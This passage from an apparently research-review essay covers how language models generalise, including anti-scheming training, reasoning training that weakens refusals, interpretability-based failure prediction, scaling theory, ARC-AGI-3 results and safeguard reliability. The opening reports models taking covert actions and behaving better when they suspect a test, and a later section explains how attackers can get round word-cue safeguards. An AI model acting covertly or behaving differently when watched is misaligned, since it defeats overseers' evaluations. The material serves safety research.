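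The improvement carried over better than we would expect if the model had learned only to react to the wording of its training examples. But the researchers could not rule out that some of the drop in covert actions came from models recognising the evaluations. The models often wrote that they might be taking a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this belief made covert actions rarer, while its absence made them more common. A model that behaves well because a situation looks like a test is relying on a cue that may be missing in real use.

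The remaining failures also matter over long tasks. A model with a 0.4% chance of acting covertly on each of 100 independent occasions would do so at least once about 33% of the time. The researchers could still provoke misbehaviour when they tried further, which suggests that the failures are not evenly spread.

### Reasoning training that weakens safety

When developers train models to reason, they usually use mathematics and code, not safety rules. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared open reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights with ordinary assistants from the same families. They grouped the reasoning models by training method: written examples of reasoning, reinforcement learning (rewards for good results), or distillation (imitating a stronger model). The table shows averages for each group, in per cent.

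| Measure | Ordinary assistants | Written examples | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Refusals of ordinary moral questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |

The damage was uneven. Models trained on written examples produced more toxic text but also refused most ordinary moral questions, so they had not simply become more permissive. Distilled models protected private data better. When the prompt included examples of refusing to reveal such data, they leaked it in 5.1% of cases, compared with 22.4% for the ordinary assistants and 82.7% for models trained on written examples.

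Not all of these differences are losses caused by reasoning training. One pair consists of DeepSeek's smallest distilled model and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but DeepSeek built the distilled model from a mathematics model, not from the Instruct model, so the distilled model may never have had the safety behaviour that Kini and colleagues report as missing.

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 harmless examples of reasoning about mathematics, code and other problems. After training, the smaller model fulfilled 20.3% of 300 harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the larger one fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%.

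The team counted the effect as present when safety got worse while reasoning was preserved or improved. Two runs with a 14-billion-weight Qwen model did not meet this criterion, and neither did Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B, or the smallest Qwen model trained on a different mathematics dataset. Where safety did get worse, scores on hard reasoning tests barely changed, so the loss did not come from a large gain in reasoning ability. Training the same models on the same number of harmless examples without reasoning would show whether the reasoning in the training examples matters.

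Zhu and colleagues also applied classifiers to the internal states of the two affected models. After training, a simple classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy, but another, which predicted whether the model would refuse, had become no better than always guessing the more common outcome. They conclude that the models still recognise harm but no longer act on it, which overstates the change, because both models still failed to fulfil about three quarters of the harmful requests. The weaker claim, that training disturbed the decision to refuse more than the recognition of harm, agrees with what Simhi and colleagues saw in the managers' dilemmas.

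The team then added a training penalty for moving the model's internal state along a direction that separates refusing from complying. This restored safety in both models and preserved their reasoning scores, so the loss of safety behaviour is avoidable, at least in these two.

### Why a safety judgement is harder to check

A simple program can check every move in the Tower of Hanoi, and a calculator can check every column in an addition problem. Such checks make long procedures reliable because the checker doesn't share the model's errors. They also make the training signal accurate, since only correct answers are rewarded. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be possible to check each step exactly in less structured areas.

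Some parts of a safety judgement can be checked. A model can look up a film's age rating or the safe dose of a medicine, and a program can compare the result with the user's stated age. But the decision often depends on other questions, such as what the user intends, whether the information would add to the danger, and how much risk is acceptable. No outside record settles these questions at the time, and people who have read the same rules may disagree about them.

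Developers therefore use another model or people as the grader. A grader can catch careless mistakes, but one that reacts to the same harm cues as the model will approve the same misjudgements. Adding more steps or reviews by similar models then helps little, because the errors are correlated. Reviewers with different information, such as a specialist who knows how people misuse a chemical, would be more likely to notice the error.

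## Predicting failures from a model's internal mechanism

A researcher who can look inside a model has information that its answers don't contain. If heuristics make a model brittle, someone who knows them should be able to predict where it will fail.

To be useful, a forecast based on a model's internal mechanism has to predict failures better than easier-to-get measures do, such as the model's confidence in its answer or its failure rate on similar questions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

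### Checking for the usual mechanism

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predict whether a language model's answer is right by checking whether the model produced it in its usual way. They look for a *causal variable*, an intermediate value that the model computes and then uses to choose its answer. In one task, the model reads that Anna and Ben were working at a school and that Ben decided to give a book to someone. It must name the person mentioned only once, Anna. The causal variable is whether that name came first or second.

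To find the variable in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the team trained a method that searches for a part of the model's internal vector. Copying that part from one question into another should change the answer as the variable predicts. The team then used the variable in two ways.

*Counterfactual simulation* copies the variable from a new question into questions that the model has already answered correctly. Suppose one of these is about Carl and Dana, and the right answer is Dana, the second name. If the copied part stands for "first", the model should now answer Carl. The researchers repeat this with k solved questions and compute

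score = (number of expected answers) / k.

A low score suggests that the new answer did not come from the usual variable, so the method predicts that the answer is wrong. Using many solved questions averages out the effect of everything else in them.

*Value probing* uses a simple classifier that the researchers train on solved questions to read the variable's value. The classifier's certainty on a new question is the score. If the model's internal state lies between those for "first" and "second", the certainty is low and the method predicts an error. Once the researchers have located the variable, the method needs no copying.

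Value probing can't detect errors in which the model clearly encodes the wrong value. For example, if the model encodes "second" when the right value is "first", the classifier's confidence will still be high. Counterfactual simulation also misses these errors when it takes the expected value from the model's own answer. For the names task, Huang and colleagues also allow the expected value to come from the question, which would catch such errors but requires the researcher to know the right answer already.

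### Scores on familiar and altered questions

The other four tasks were to judge whether a price lies in a given range, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and hide knowledge of Harry Potter. In the last task, the model is instructed to pretend not to know the books, and a user asks which book a passage comes from. The researchers changed details that should not affect the answer and chose changes that lowered accuracy. For example, writing the names in Chinese reduced accuracy from 98% to 83%.

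They compared their methods with two common predictors. One is *confidence*, the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. The other is a *correctness probe*, a classifier trained on right and wrong answers using the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt.

The table below shows *AUC*, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Each cell shows the AUC on familiar questions, then on altered ones. Confidence and counterfactual simulation have several versions, so their cells show the best version in each setting.

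| Task and alteration | Confidence | Correctness probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency sign | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Unrepeated name, names in Chinese | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| City's country, different examples | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.93 |
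| Multiple choice, distracting option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

The correctness probe did well on familiar questions but often lost much of its accuracy on altered ones. Counterfactual simulation was more reliable there and scored highest on eight of the ten alterations the team tested. Value probing was much less reliable. Once the variable is known, counterfactual simulation also needs no examples of wrong answers, which is useful when failures are rare.

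Counterfactual simulation has the smallest advantage over confidence scores on the task closest to safety. With the reworded Harry Potter request, it beat the best confidence score by 0.03, less than the 0.06 by which its own score varied between data samples. When the passage was longer, one version of confidence scored 0.93, while one version of counterfactual simulation scored 0.86.

A predictor with an AUC of 0.77 would also produce many false alarms. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but the model succeeded on 92% of the reworded requests. Such a predictor might flag 70% of the failures and 30% of the successes. In 100 requests, it would flag about 6 failures and 28 successes, so only about one in six flagged requests would be a failure.

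A strong causal effect doesn't guarantee a good prediction either. Some early-layer states strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them just as easily when it goes on to make a mistake. The same could be true of the harm cues that Misra and colleagues patched, since they affected the answer only in early layers.

These results partly support inferring failures from mechanism, because answers that did not come from the usual variable were more often wrong. The study did not compare heuristics with algorithms, so it doesn't show that heuristics fail more often. The method depends on how much of the mechanism researchers know. For the exam questions, the variable is the position of the chosen option, which has nothing to do with how the model reasons about law or algebra. The method also needs the altered question itself, so it can detect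 a likely error only after the input has arrived.

### Forecasts from familiar inputs alone

A harder task is to predict how a model will treat unfamiliar inputs by studying it only on familiar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues did this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), using 270 small transformers trained to classify strings of parentheses. In training, every string was either properly nested, like (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. The unfamiliar strings, such as )(, had equal numbers but were not properly nested, so the two rules gave opposite answers.

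All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they differed widely in how they treated unfamiliar ones. Some counted the parentheses, some mostly checked the nesting, and another 18 accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis. These 18 can't have relied on that heuristic for familiar strings, because it gets half of the unequal ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect it was left over from an earlier stage of training. A heuristic can therefore determine a model's answers on unfamiliar inputs even if it has no visible effect on ordinary tests.

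The researchers predicted which rule a model would follow by looking at what its attention heads attended to at the end of familiar strings. A string is badly nested if, at any position, the closing parentheses so far outnumber the opening ones. In some heads, attention separated such positions from the rest. Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on most unfamiliar strings. About a third of the models that followed the rule had no such head.

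The researchers also fitted predictors on some models and tested them on others. The table gives the AUC for identifying models that follow the nesting rule. For the first column of results, they split the models at random. For the second, they held out all the models with a particular depth and weight decay strength.

| Information used | Random split | Unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a nesting-related head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
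| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the predictor had already seen models with the same settings, knowing how a model was trained was more useful than examining its internals. Internal evidence was useful only for unfamiliar settings. Comparing the predictor's score with what simple outside information can achieve, such as how the model was trained, therefore matters as much as the score.

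### Predictive patterns that work against the rule

Li and colleagues then tested whether the nesting-related heads cause the behaviour they predict. They made every head spread its attention evenly, which erases any attention pattern. Models with heads that always favour positions with too many closing parentheses became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected if those heads help apply the rule. But models with heads that favour different positions depending on how the string ends became better at rejecting them, so these heads were apparently working against the nesting rule despite being associated with it.

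An internal pattern may reveal which rule a model learned even if the pattern is a side effect of the training that produced the rule, or a part that malfunctions on unfamiliar inputs. This weakens Huang and colleagues' assumption that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. However, Huang and colleagues predict single answers from one model, while Li and colleagues predict which of several rules each model in a large group has learned.

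The evidence of suppression is also less direct than it seems, because it comes from classifying the heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, while the forecast uses their behaviour on familiar ones. When the researchers classified the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, erasing attention tended to make both groups of models worse at the nesting rule. About a quarter of the heads that change their preference behaved differently on the unfamiliar strings.

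In a second experiment, 79 small language models learned to turn statements into questions. Some attention heads attended to the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does" in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". These heads predicted whether a model would move the right word to the front of an unfamiliar sentence, with an AUC of 0.76. Removing the heads' attention patterns changed almost nothing. Li and colleagues describe the suppression they found with parentheses as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

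If a pattern is only a symptom, researchers need many comparable models to learn what it predicts, but a developer usually has only a few large ones. Changing the pattern may also fail to correct the behaviour, or make it worse.

Ablation on familiar inputs can also be misleading. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). Most of the circuit studies of arithmetic tested components on problems the model could already solve, so their estimates of which components matter may not hold for other problems.

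### A contest with harder problems

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a contest that Štefánik and colleagues are organising, uses much larger models and olympiad mathematics. Each entry receives a problem, a model that solves it and a type of alteration, and must predict whether the model will still solve altered versions of the problem. The organisers create these versions from templates like those of GSM-Symbolic.

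The organisers plan to use 150 problems for training and 30 private ones for the final test. Each problem will have at least eight models, giving about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. A model counts as fragile if it fails on most of the altered versions, so one that fails on 40% would count as robust unless the organisers exclude the case as unclear.

Two published baselines cover one model with 8 billion weights, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. A probe of its internal state at the last token of the problem predicted fragility correctly in 58.4% of cases. A classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it wrote its reasoning reached 69.2%. Guessing would give 50%. The error ranges are wide, at 7.5 and 10.1 percentage points, and both figures are the best among several types of classifier. The results suggest that fragility is partly predictable, but they don't show that the probe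 is much better than guessing or that the uncertainty classifier is better than the probe.

Neither baseline identifies a mechanism. The rules allow entries to use token probabilities and other behavioural statistics, so a winning entry need not identify one either. An entry might do well by learning which models are generally fragile or which problems are hard. The organisers expect that a model's behaviour on the original problem usually won't be enough to predict its fragility, but acknowledge that this is an assumption. To show that the internal evidence helped, an entry would have to beat a predictor that uses only the problem, the model's name and its written answers.

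If the 240 test cases were independent, a score near 50% could be off by about 6 percentage points in either direction. Because they come from only 30 problems, the true uncertainty is probably larger. Štefánik and colleagues list 25 October 2026 as the entry deadline on the contest's website, and their proposal schedules the final results for 1 December.

### A matching test for judgements about harm

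Researchers have done parts of a similar test for safety. In the Harry Potter task, they use a refusal variable to predict whether a model will withhold information, but the information is harmless and the model only has to follow an instruction. Misra and colleagues identified specific harm cues and patched them, but did not use the results to predict failures on new requests. A full test would identify and patch harm cues, then use the results to predict which new requests the model will get wrong.

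It would begin with requests in which the harm cue and the actual harm don't always occur together, as in these constructed examples.

| Request | Harm cue | Harmful | Response if the cue decides | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a frozen program? | Yes | No | Refuse | Help |
| How can I read my partner's messages without her knowing? | No | Yes | Help | Refuse |
| How do I kill my neighbour's dog? | Yes | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
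| How do I restart my router? | No | No | Help | Help |

Only the first two can show whether the cue or the harm decides the response. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, explain the problem with an imagined translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that responds to "doctor" would look the same as one that responds to "male". Similarly, if harm and alarming words always appear together, a neuron that seems to detect harm may only detect the words.

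Researchers would then look for two variables, one for the cue and one for the harm, by swapping parts of the model's internal state between requests. If the cue variable controls the decision, moving it from the frozen-program request into the router request should make the model refuse, even though neither request is harmful. Moving the harm variable between the same two requests should not change the decision.

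Next, they would use these variables to predict the model's response to each new request, and record the predictions before seeing any answers. The new requests should cover topics, languages and formats that were not used to find the variables. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a refusal feature found in chat-formatted text failed to carry over to ordinary web text. The predictions should distinguish harmless requests that the model will refuse from harmful ones that it will fulfil, since these errors have different consequences.

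A behavioural predictor would forecast the same responses. It could use the text of each request, the model's confidence and its responses to similar requests, but no internal states. It should be given the same training requests and the words that count as cues. Otherwise, the internal method might be more accurate only because its designers had specified what to look for.

The test would need to be large because failures may be rare. If the model fails on 5% of requests, 1,000 requests would produce about 50 failures. An AUC near 0.78 would then be uncertain by about ±0.08, which may be too much to distinguish a good predictor from a slightly better one. People would also have to agree on which requests are harmful, so the first version should leave out disputed cases.

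If the cue variable predicted failures on new requests better than the behavioural predictor did, that would be good evidence that a heuristic makes the model's judgement brittle and that interpretability is worth the effort. If the two predicted equally well, the heuristic might still be real, but developers could find the same failures without interpretability. If the cue variable worked only on requests like those used to find it, researchers would have described the model's behaviour on familiar cases without explaining its failures elsewhere.

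## What the heuristic picture predicts about future capabilities

Some people also use the view that models are bags of heuristics to forecast what later models will be able to do. If models improve by learning more narrow rules, their abilities should grow gradually and unevenly, and they should do poorly on tasks unlike any in their training.

Sodium argued in the 2024 LessWrong post that if models run on heuristics, we have less reason to expect sudden jumps in capability and more reason to expect systems that are very good at some things and still bad at others. Such systems could be very useful economically. A gloomier forecast in *tailcalled's shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread, is that AI will mostly serve as a more flexible interface to text, and that its heuristics will lag on more important matters because knowledgeable people will choose not to give it more of them.

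Weakness on unfamiliar tasks follows less directly from the heuristic picture, because it depends on how well the heuristics combine. Sodium thinks networks generalise by combining heuristics in ways that never occurred in training, and suggests, with less confidence, that enough heuristics and combinations could produce artificial general intelligence. Sodium also quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who expected the heuristics to become more general as systems grew more powerful.

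The heuristic picture is therefore consistent with both modest and dramatic forecasts. Sodium concedes this, since heuristics can approximate any function and so are compatible with any high-level behaviour. A falsifiable forecast needs a further assumption, such as one about the order in which models learn their rules.

### Skills learned in order of use

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why a model's average *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as models grow, while particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. It proposes that knowledge comes in indivisible units called quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. A unit may be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill.

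Suppose that models learn the most frequently used skills first, and that the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(a+1), where a is a positive number. Suppose also that each token needs at most one skill, and that every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it. After a model has learned n skills, the loss it could still remove comes from all the skills it lacks:

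remaining loss ∝ Σ k^−(a+1) over all k > n ≈ n^−a / a.

The sum is close to the area under the curve k^−(a+1) from n onwards, which gives the expression on the right. If each skill takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to the size of the model, so as the model grows, the loss follows the same law.

With a = 1, the second skill is needed a quarter as often as the first, and the third a ninth as often. The table shows the result.

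| Skills learned | Removable loss still remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2% |
| 2 | 24.0% |
| 4 | 13.5% |
| 8 | 7.1% |
| 16 | 3.7% |
| 32 | 1.9% |

Each doubling of the number of skills learned comes closer to halving the remaining error, and the points on a graph soon form a smooth curve, even though the model learns each skill all at once. The thousandth skill is needed for about one token in 1.6 million, so learning it barely changes the average error, but the model goes from failing to succeeding on those tokens. A skill that matters a lot for safety could be this rare in ordinary text.

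Michaud and colleagues produced this effect in small networks. They built 500 tasks, and in each one the network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Some tasks appeared much more often than others. The network learned each task fairly abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, but the average loss fell smoothly.

Real language models fit the theory less neatly. Across the first six of seven Pythia models, average loss fell with size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083. At that rate, doubling a model's size lowers its loss by about 5.6%, and halving the loss takes a model about 4,200 times as large. But on most individual tokens, the loss improved at several sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues can explain this if many skills contribute to predicting one token, but they acknowledge that a smooth underlying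 process might be a simpler explanation.

They also tried to count the skills in the smallest Pythia model. They grouped 10,000 tokens by how training on each would change the model's weights, assuming that tokens with similar changes use the same skill. One group consisted of numbers that continue a sequence. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicts −1.08, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. With an uncertainty of 0.2, a could lie between 0.04 and 0.44. At 0.44, halving the loss would take a model only about five times as large, so the measurement is much too rough for forecasting.

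### What a smooth curve leaves open

The derivation does not depend on how each skill works internally. The loss curve would be the same whether every skill were a narrow heuristic or a general algorithm, provided that the frequencies were the same. Even grokking, an abrupt change from memorising to solving, could fail to show in the average if it happened on one rare task at a time. Smooth progress is therefore not evidence for a bag of heuristics, and a smooth loss curve gives no assurance that particular abilities will arrive gradually.

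Other theories predict similar curves. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) describes learning as crossing barriers. It derives a power law for the waiting times by assuming that the barriers' heights follow an exponential distribution. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps.

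Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting particular skills by estimating how often each would help a model predict its training text. If a skill takes 1,000 relevant examples to learn and one document in 10 million contains such an example, the model needs about 10 billion documents, or twice as many if the examples are half as common.

In the theory that Huang and colleagues tested on OLMo models, a complex task is harder to retain than a simple one that appears equally often. They also point out that, under ordinary scaling laws, a small model will miss some of what a larger one learns, even with unlimited data. But later training can still teach a small model tasks it failed to learn from its original text, including tasks that rarely appeared there.

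Much of that later training uses reinforcement learning, for which the theory is less developed. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) applied the quantization model to AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. The frequencies of board positions followed a power law in Connect Four and Pentago, but according to the paper, there was no known complete model that explains scaling in any form of reinforcement learning. Forecasts based on how often skills appear in web text may therefore be of little use for a model that has been trained on a task with reinforcement learning.

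### A test built from unfamiliar games

The prediction that models will be weak on novel tasks is the easiest to check. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model in small turn-based games, all of which people can solve, without telling it the rules or the goal. The model has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what to aim for and plan its moves.

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Both scores come from the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games and determines what the model can carry over from one move to the next.

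Anyone who predicted that language models would remain helpless in unfamiliar games because their internal rules are narrow would have been proved wrong within six months. The models may still consist of heuristics, since heuristics that combine well might also produce this result, but the narrowness of the rules was not enough to justify the prediction.

Astra's notes suggest how a model that relies on narrow rules could handle a new game. The model wrote down objects, coordinates, game rules and planned actions in its own shorthand. In a separate set-up where it could run code, it wrote a navigation program for a maze game, added code for combat and for moving patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened. The research on written reasoning suggests that a model can build general procedures in text or code without having a matching general procedure inside its network.

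ARC Prize also made a forecast that failed. It expected that a model able to solve a game would still need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. But with a harness that suits OpenAI's models, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as close to all-or-nothing, meaning that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

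It is harder to say whether the rise was a jump. ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change", but steady gains in the parts of a task can look like a leap in the whole. Suppose a model had to succeed at exploring, modelling, choosing a goal and planning, with the same chance of success at each. If that chance rose steadily from 27% to 89%, the chance of succeeding at all four would rise from about 0.5% to 63%. The benchmark's actual scoring is more complicated than this. The quantization model also allows leaps, when a task needs skills that are learned close together.

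The games have limits too. They have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity of the real world. Some of the games are public, so developers can practise on them, although the scores above come from a non-public set. Success on these games is evidence about new games of the same kind, but a request that is harmful in a way nobody has thought of may be new in a different sense.

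### Uneven skill, and how much of it is the set-up

The forecast of uneven ability has been more accurate. ARC Prize's *Results* gives scores on ARC-AGI-3 and on its predecessor ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles do not require exploration. The scores selected here are from July to November 2026.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
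| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have nearly the same score on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but are 70 points apart on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Their ARC-AGI-2 scores alone gave no sign of that gap. GPT-6.2 no longer shows this unevenness, at least between these two tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3 in November.

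ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either of two harnesses, and its results table doesn't show which one each model used. The standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The November scores may therefore not be comparable with the earlier ones, which began at 0.50%, and the gap between Sonnet and Inkling may be partly due to the harness.

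The effect of the harness is a reason to forecast cautiously. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other, even though its weights, and any heuristics or algorithms stored in them, were identical.

An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows the same thing more starkly. Its low scores on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI because it had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. The Decoder reported that the official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened when the company let the model retain its reasoning and condense old material. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. Its low scores were therefore largely due to a lack of memory rather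 than a lack of reasoning ability.

### How often a model succeeds

A model can also score well and still be unreliable. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. For each model, it estimates the task lengths at which the success rate is 50% and 80%. The 80% length is substantially shorter, and this gap has persisted as models have improved.

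Some gap between the lengths of task a model can complete at different success rates is unavoidable. If a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work and completes half of all ten-hour tasks, it will complete 80% of tasks that take about 3 hours 13 minutes and 99% of tasks that take about 9 minutes. A much wider gap would suggest that some tasks are far harder for the model than others of the same length. Heuristics that work in only some cases would have this effect, but so would missing knowledge or a tool that is awkward to use.

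Repeated attempts at the same question are more informative. In a test where models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all five independent attempts for 62.5% of the questions, according to an OpenAI figure reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

If all the questions were equally hard and the errors random, the model would be right about 91% of the time on any one attempt and would answer nearly every question correctly at least once. But the 62.5% figure would be the same if the model always answered those questions correctly and always failed the rest, in which case trying again would not help. Publishing the number of questions with one, two, three or four right answers would distinguish these cases, and would be worth doing for any capability that could cause harm.

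### Unreliable capabilities and unreliable safeguards

It is tempting to find unreliability reassuring, since a model that often fails seems unlikely to be dangerous. But a person who wants to misuse a model may need only one success. If each attempt at a harmful task succeeds 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

Longer tasks offer less protection than they seem to if the user can check each stage. With five stages and a 30% chance of success at each, about one run in 400 succeeds. If the user can test the result of each stage and try each one up to ten times, the chance of finishing rises to about 87%.

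A safeguard has to be far more reliable than an attack. If it fails once in 1,000 requests, it will fail about ten times in 10,000, and a popular assistant receives far more requests than that. That failure rate may be too high for a safeguard, even though it would be excellent for an accountant. An attacker, however, may be able to use a model that succeeds too rarely to be useful for accounting.

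The 97% figure assumes that the attempts are independent and that the user can recognise a success. If the model lacks a rule that the task needs, all ten attempts may fail for the same reason. Some harmful acts also can't be repeated, because the first failure alerts the victim or uses up the materials. Missing heuristics would cause systematic failures, which give some protection against harmful capabilities until someone rewords the task, supplies the missing information or breaks the problem up differently.

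Systematic failures are a particular problem for a safeguard because an attacker can exploit them. Suppose a safeguard reacts to certain words and misses the one request in 1,000 that happens to avoid them. An attacker who discovers this can avoid those words every time, so the failure rate on that person's requests may approach 100%, while the average over ordinary users hardly changes. Heuristic mechanisms could thus leave a model with a usable harmful capability and an inadequate safeguard against it.

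### What a forecaster has to measure

Mechanism studies help forecasters most in choosing what to test. They give reasons to test rare cases and cases where a familiar cue is misleading, and to distrust averages over common cases. Forecasters cannot yet use them to predict when a capability will appear or how far it can improve. Even with a complete list of the rules in today's models, forecasters would not know which rules the next model will learn, how it will combine them, or what memory and tools its developers will give it.

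Answering those questions requires testing each new model directly. For a dangerous capability, testers should use the best set-up a determined user could assemble, allow repeated attempts, and record how successes are spread across tasks. For a safeguard, they should let attackers adapt to it and reuse whatever works, and measure failures in ordinary use.

Ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If a safeguard blocks all of 1,000 independent harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or about 30 failures in 10,000 similar requests.
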